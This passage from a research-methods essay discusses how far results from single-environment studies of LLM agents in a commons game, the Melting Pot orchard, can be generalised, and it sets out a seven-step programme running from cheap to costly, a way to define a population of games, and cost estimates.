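Single-environment studies are worth doing, partly because one counterexample refutes a universal claim. The orchard experiment, for example, shows that GPT-4 agents with memory and reflection do not always sustain a commons.

An experiment in one environment can also show that a failure exists, which may be enough to make a decision. A firm whose agents exhaust a shared computing budget doesn't need to test them in eleven other settings before it caps their use of it. Keeping everything else constant is also the best way to isolate a mechanism. For example, if the trees survived once researchers switched off reflection, the researchers would have good evidence that reflection causes the damage in that orchard, even if it doesn't elsewhere.

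This defence covers claims about what always happens, what can happen and why it happens, but not claims about what usually happens. The orchard experiment can't show that LLM agents do worse than people on average, or in most commons. Even if the agents really do fail, the cause may be poor perception rather than a lack of cooperation.

Researchers can generalise further from a single environment if they know the mechanism behind the result. Physicists generalise from one laboratory because they have theories about which differences between places matter. Nguyen gives the example of gravity, which works the same way on the Earth's surface as on the Moon's orbit, and notes that predictions about deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings. If researchers traced the stripped trees to GPT-4's difficulty in working out a stock from coordinates, they could predict that the model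 will do badly wherever it has to infer the stock and better wherever the stock is given as a number. They could test that prediction in a few well-chosen environments. If they knew only that the agents did worse, they would have no basis for choosing which environments to try next.

### Seven steps from cheap to costly

The programme below starts from the claim that LLM agents are less able than people to sustain a shared resource. The result of each step could narrow this claim.

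| Step | Result that would narrow the claim | What would be left of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap the model | Other models save the trees in the same architecture | A weakness of GPT-4 or its generation |
| 2. Swap the architecture and the text adapter | GPT-4 saves the trees with other software or a clearer description | A weakness of one agent design |
| 3. Change the shock | Agents cope as well as people with a different disruption | A weakness when fruit disappears |
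| 4. Add other Melting Pot environments | Agents match people outside the orchard | A weakness in orchards of this kind |
| 5. Predict held-out games | Predictions are no better than guessing the average gap | A finding about the games already tested |
| 6. Repeat with a second human population | The gap closes or reverses | A comparison with one group of people |
| 7. Mix people and agents | Agents conserve fruit when most of their partners are people | A weakness of groups made up only of agents |

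Swapping the model requires no new participants and little new code, and it is likely to affect the results. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different providers and generations differ more in cooperation than in competitive play. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which players take turns either claiming most of a pot or passing it on, and found that the choice of model affected behaviour more than the game version or prompt type did.

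The models should come from several developers, because closely related models don't provide independent evidence. Anand found that open-weight judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Related models still aren't interchangeable, since Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that modified versions of existing models cooperated at different rates from the originals.

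Researchers should test every combination of architecture and text adapter, which turns the state of the orchard into words, with at least two or three models. Changing one thing at a time would miss cases where a description helps one model but confuses another. Messing treats different agent software as different wordings of a prompt. This is a convenient way to include the software in the analysis, but it works only if all the versions measure the same thing. Kishore makes the same point about prompts, arguing that a rewording that adds a criterion is a new instrument. Likewise, an adapter that adds an instruction to protect the trees would create a different experiment.

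New kinds of shock could include an invasion by greedy bots, a period of slower regrowth or the sudden loss of a player. This is the first step that needs new human groups, because people have to face the same shocks. Anyone repeating the original shocks should also check the code. As Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues describe it, a shock skips trees with a single apple but can remove any apple from the others. Unless the code preserves the last apple, a tree with two would then lose both with a probability of 0.49 at the highest severity, and a group could lose trees through no fault of its own.

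Adding other Melting Pot environments would make it possible to estimate σ_E. Clean Up is a good candidate because apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, so cooperation means doing unrewarded work rather than taking fewer apples. Each environment needs its own text adapter and comprehension check. The scores also need a common scale, such as one running from the selfish outcome to the group's best outcome, before the gaps can be averaged.

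In a harder test, researchers would preregister forecasts of the size and direction of the gap between people and agents in games that neither has played. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, explain why splitting the data from one game isn't enough. A model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might match people's offers perfectly in a $20 dictator game, including offers that the researchers had set aside for testing. But it couldn't follow that instruction in a $5 game, where even the smallest offer would exceed the money available. A model told that it is self-interested but fair might match people's offers in both games.

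Manning and Horton built their agents by giving GPT-4o instructions that described different depths of strategic reasoning. They fitted the mix of instructions to fewer than 200 human choices in a published game, then tested the agents on new games. The agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without such instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the self-interested equilibrium did. These games mostly test strategic reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about cooperation, but the same procedure would work for a set of commons games.

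Adding a second human population takes less work than it may seem, because the same agent runs can be reused. The most informative choice would be a population known to behave differently in cooperation games. Two similar groups of students would probably show similar gaps between humans and agents, which would make the findings look more general than they are.

Mixed groups come last because they need people, agents and a shared interface at the same time. Researchers should vary both the number of agents in each group and what they tell participants about them. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) suggests that people bring expectations to a game with an AI, so an agent's effect on the group may depend partly on whether the others know it is an AI.

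The cheapest steps come first, so an early negative result can save money later. If GPT-4 saves the trees when given a clearer description, there is little reason to recruit a second population for the original comparison. If the gap remains after all seven steps, researchers can make a general claim about the range of games, agents and people they sampled.

### Which environments count

An average gap "across environments" is meaningful only if the report specifies which environments it covers. Twelve games that a team already has on its servers are not a random sample of any wider set of environments, and designers tend to build games that they expect to be interesting.

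Manning and Horton solved this by first defining a population of games. They listed the features a game could have, such as the range of choices and the size of the bonus, and took every combination, which gave 883,320 games. They then drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. Because the draw was random, the margins of error apply to all 883,320 games, including those nobody played.

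A population of commons could start with eight features: the regrowth rate, the number of players, the stock below which regrowth stops, how much of the stock players can see, whether they can talk, the length of the game, the type of shock and whether players can block one another. Three values for each would give 6,561 possible games. Some won't be dilemmas, because regrowth is so fast that selfish play does no harm. The researchers should exclude these by a rule fixed in advance, for example by dropping any game in which selfish play would achieve the group's best result.

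The population can be too narrow or too broad. A narrow one, such as orchards that differ only in their number of trees, would give a small σ_E and a precise estimate, but the result would interest few people. A very broad one might mix commons in which people lead by 0.3 with one-shot dilemmas in which agents lead by 0.3, and the average gap of zero would describe neither. The early study *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found such a contrast, with models doing well in games that reward self-interest and worse in games that require coordination. Reporting the gap separately for each type of game avoids the problem but requires enough games of each type.

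Drawing every combination with equal probability also gives unusual games as much weight as common ones. That is reasonable for a scientific claim about commons, but a company that wants to predict its agents' behaviour should give more weight to the conditions they will face.

### What it would cost

The design with 12 environments, five architectures and three episodes of each combination would take 180 runs. The Bogotá team's 2024 experiments cost $7 to $16 per run, and at those prices the agents would cost between about $1,300 and $2,900. Prices have changed since then, and the newest models may cost more per run, but agents are unlikely to be the main expense.

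The human sessions can also be spread across many environments. Three groups of three people in each of the 12 environments make 108 participants. If each plays for an hour at $15, they cost $1,620, and a second population would cost another $1,620. Three groups are too few to measure the gap well in any one environment, but the average gap over all 12 would be fairly precise. Ten groups per environment would cost $5,400 per population and allow a rough comparison within each environment.

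Building the environments would probably cost more than running them. Each needs rules, an on-screen interface for people, a text adapter for agents, comprehension questions and a calculation of the best and the selfish outcomes. At two weeks each, 12 environments would take one engineer almost half a year. Variants of a single adjustable game are much quicker to produce, which is a practical reason to start with a population of commons games before moving on to other dilemmas.

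A pilot can show where the money is best spent. Messing recommends estimating the sources of variation from a small sample, then projecting the error of larger designs. For a safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected error by 49% at nine times the cost. A far larger design, with eight repetitions of everything, cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. For the orchard, two episodes of each combination of four environments and three architectures would take 24 agent runs and cost less than $400. Four environments are too few to estimate σ_E precisely, but they might be enough to show whether to spend more on another environment or another architecture.
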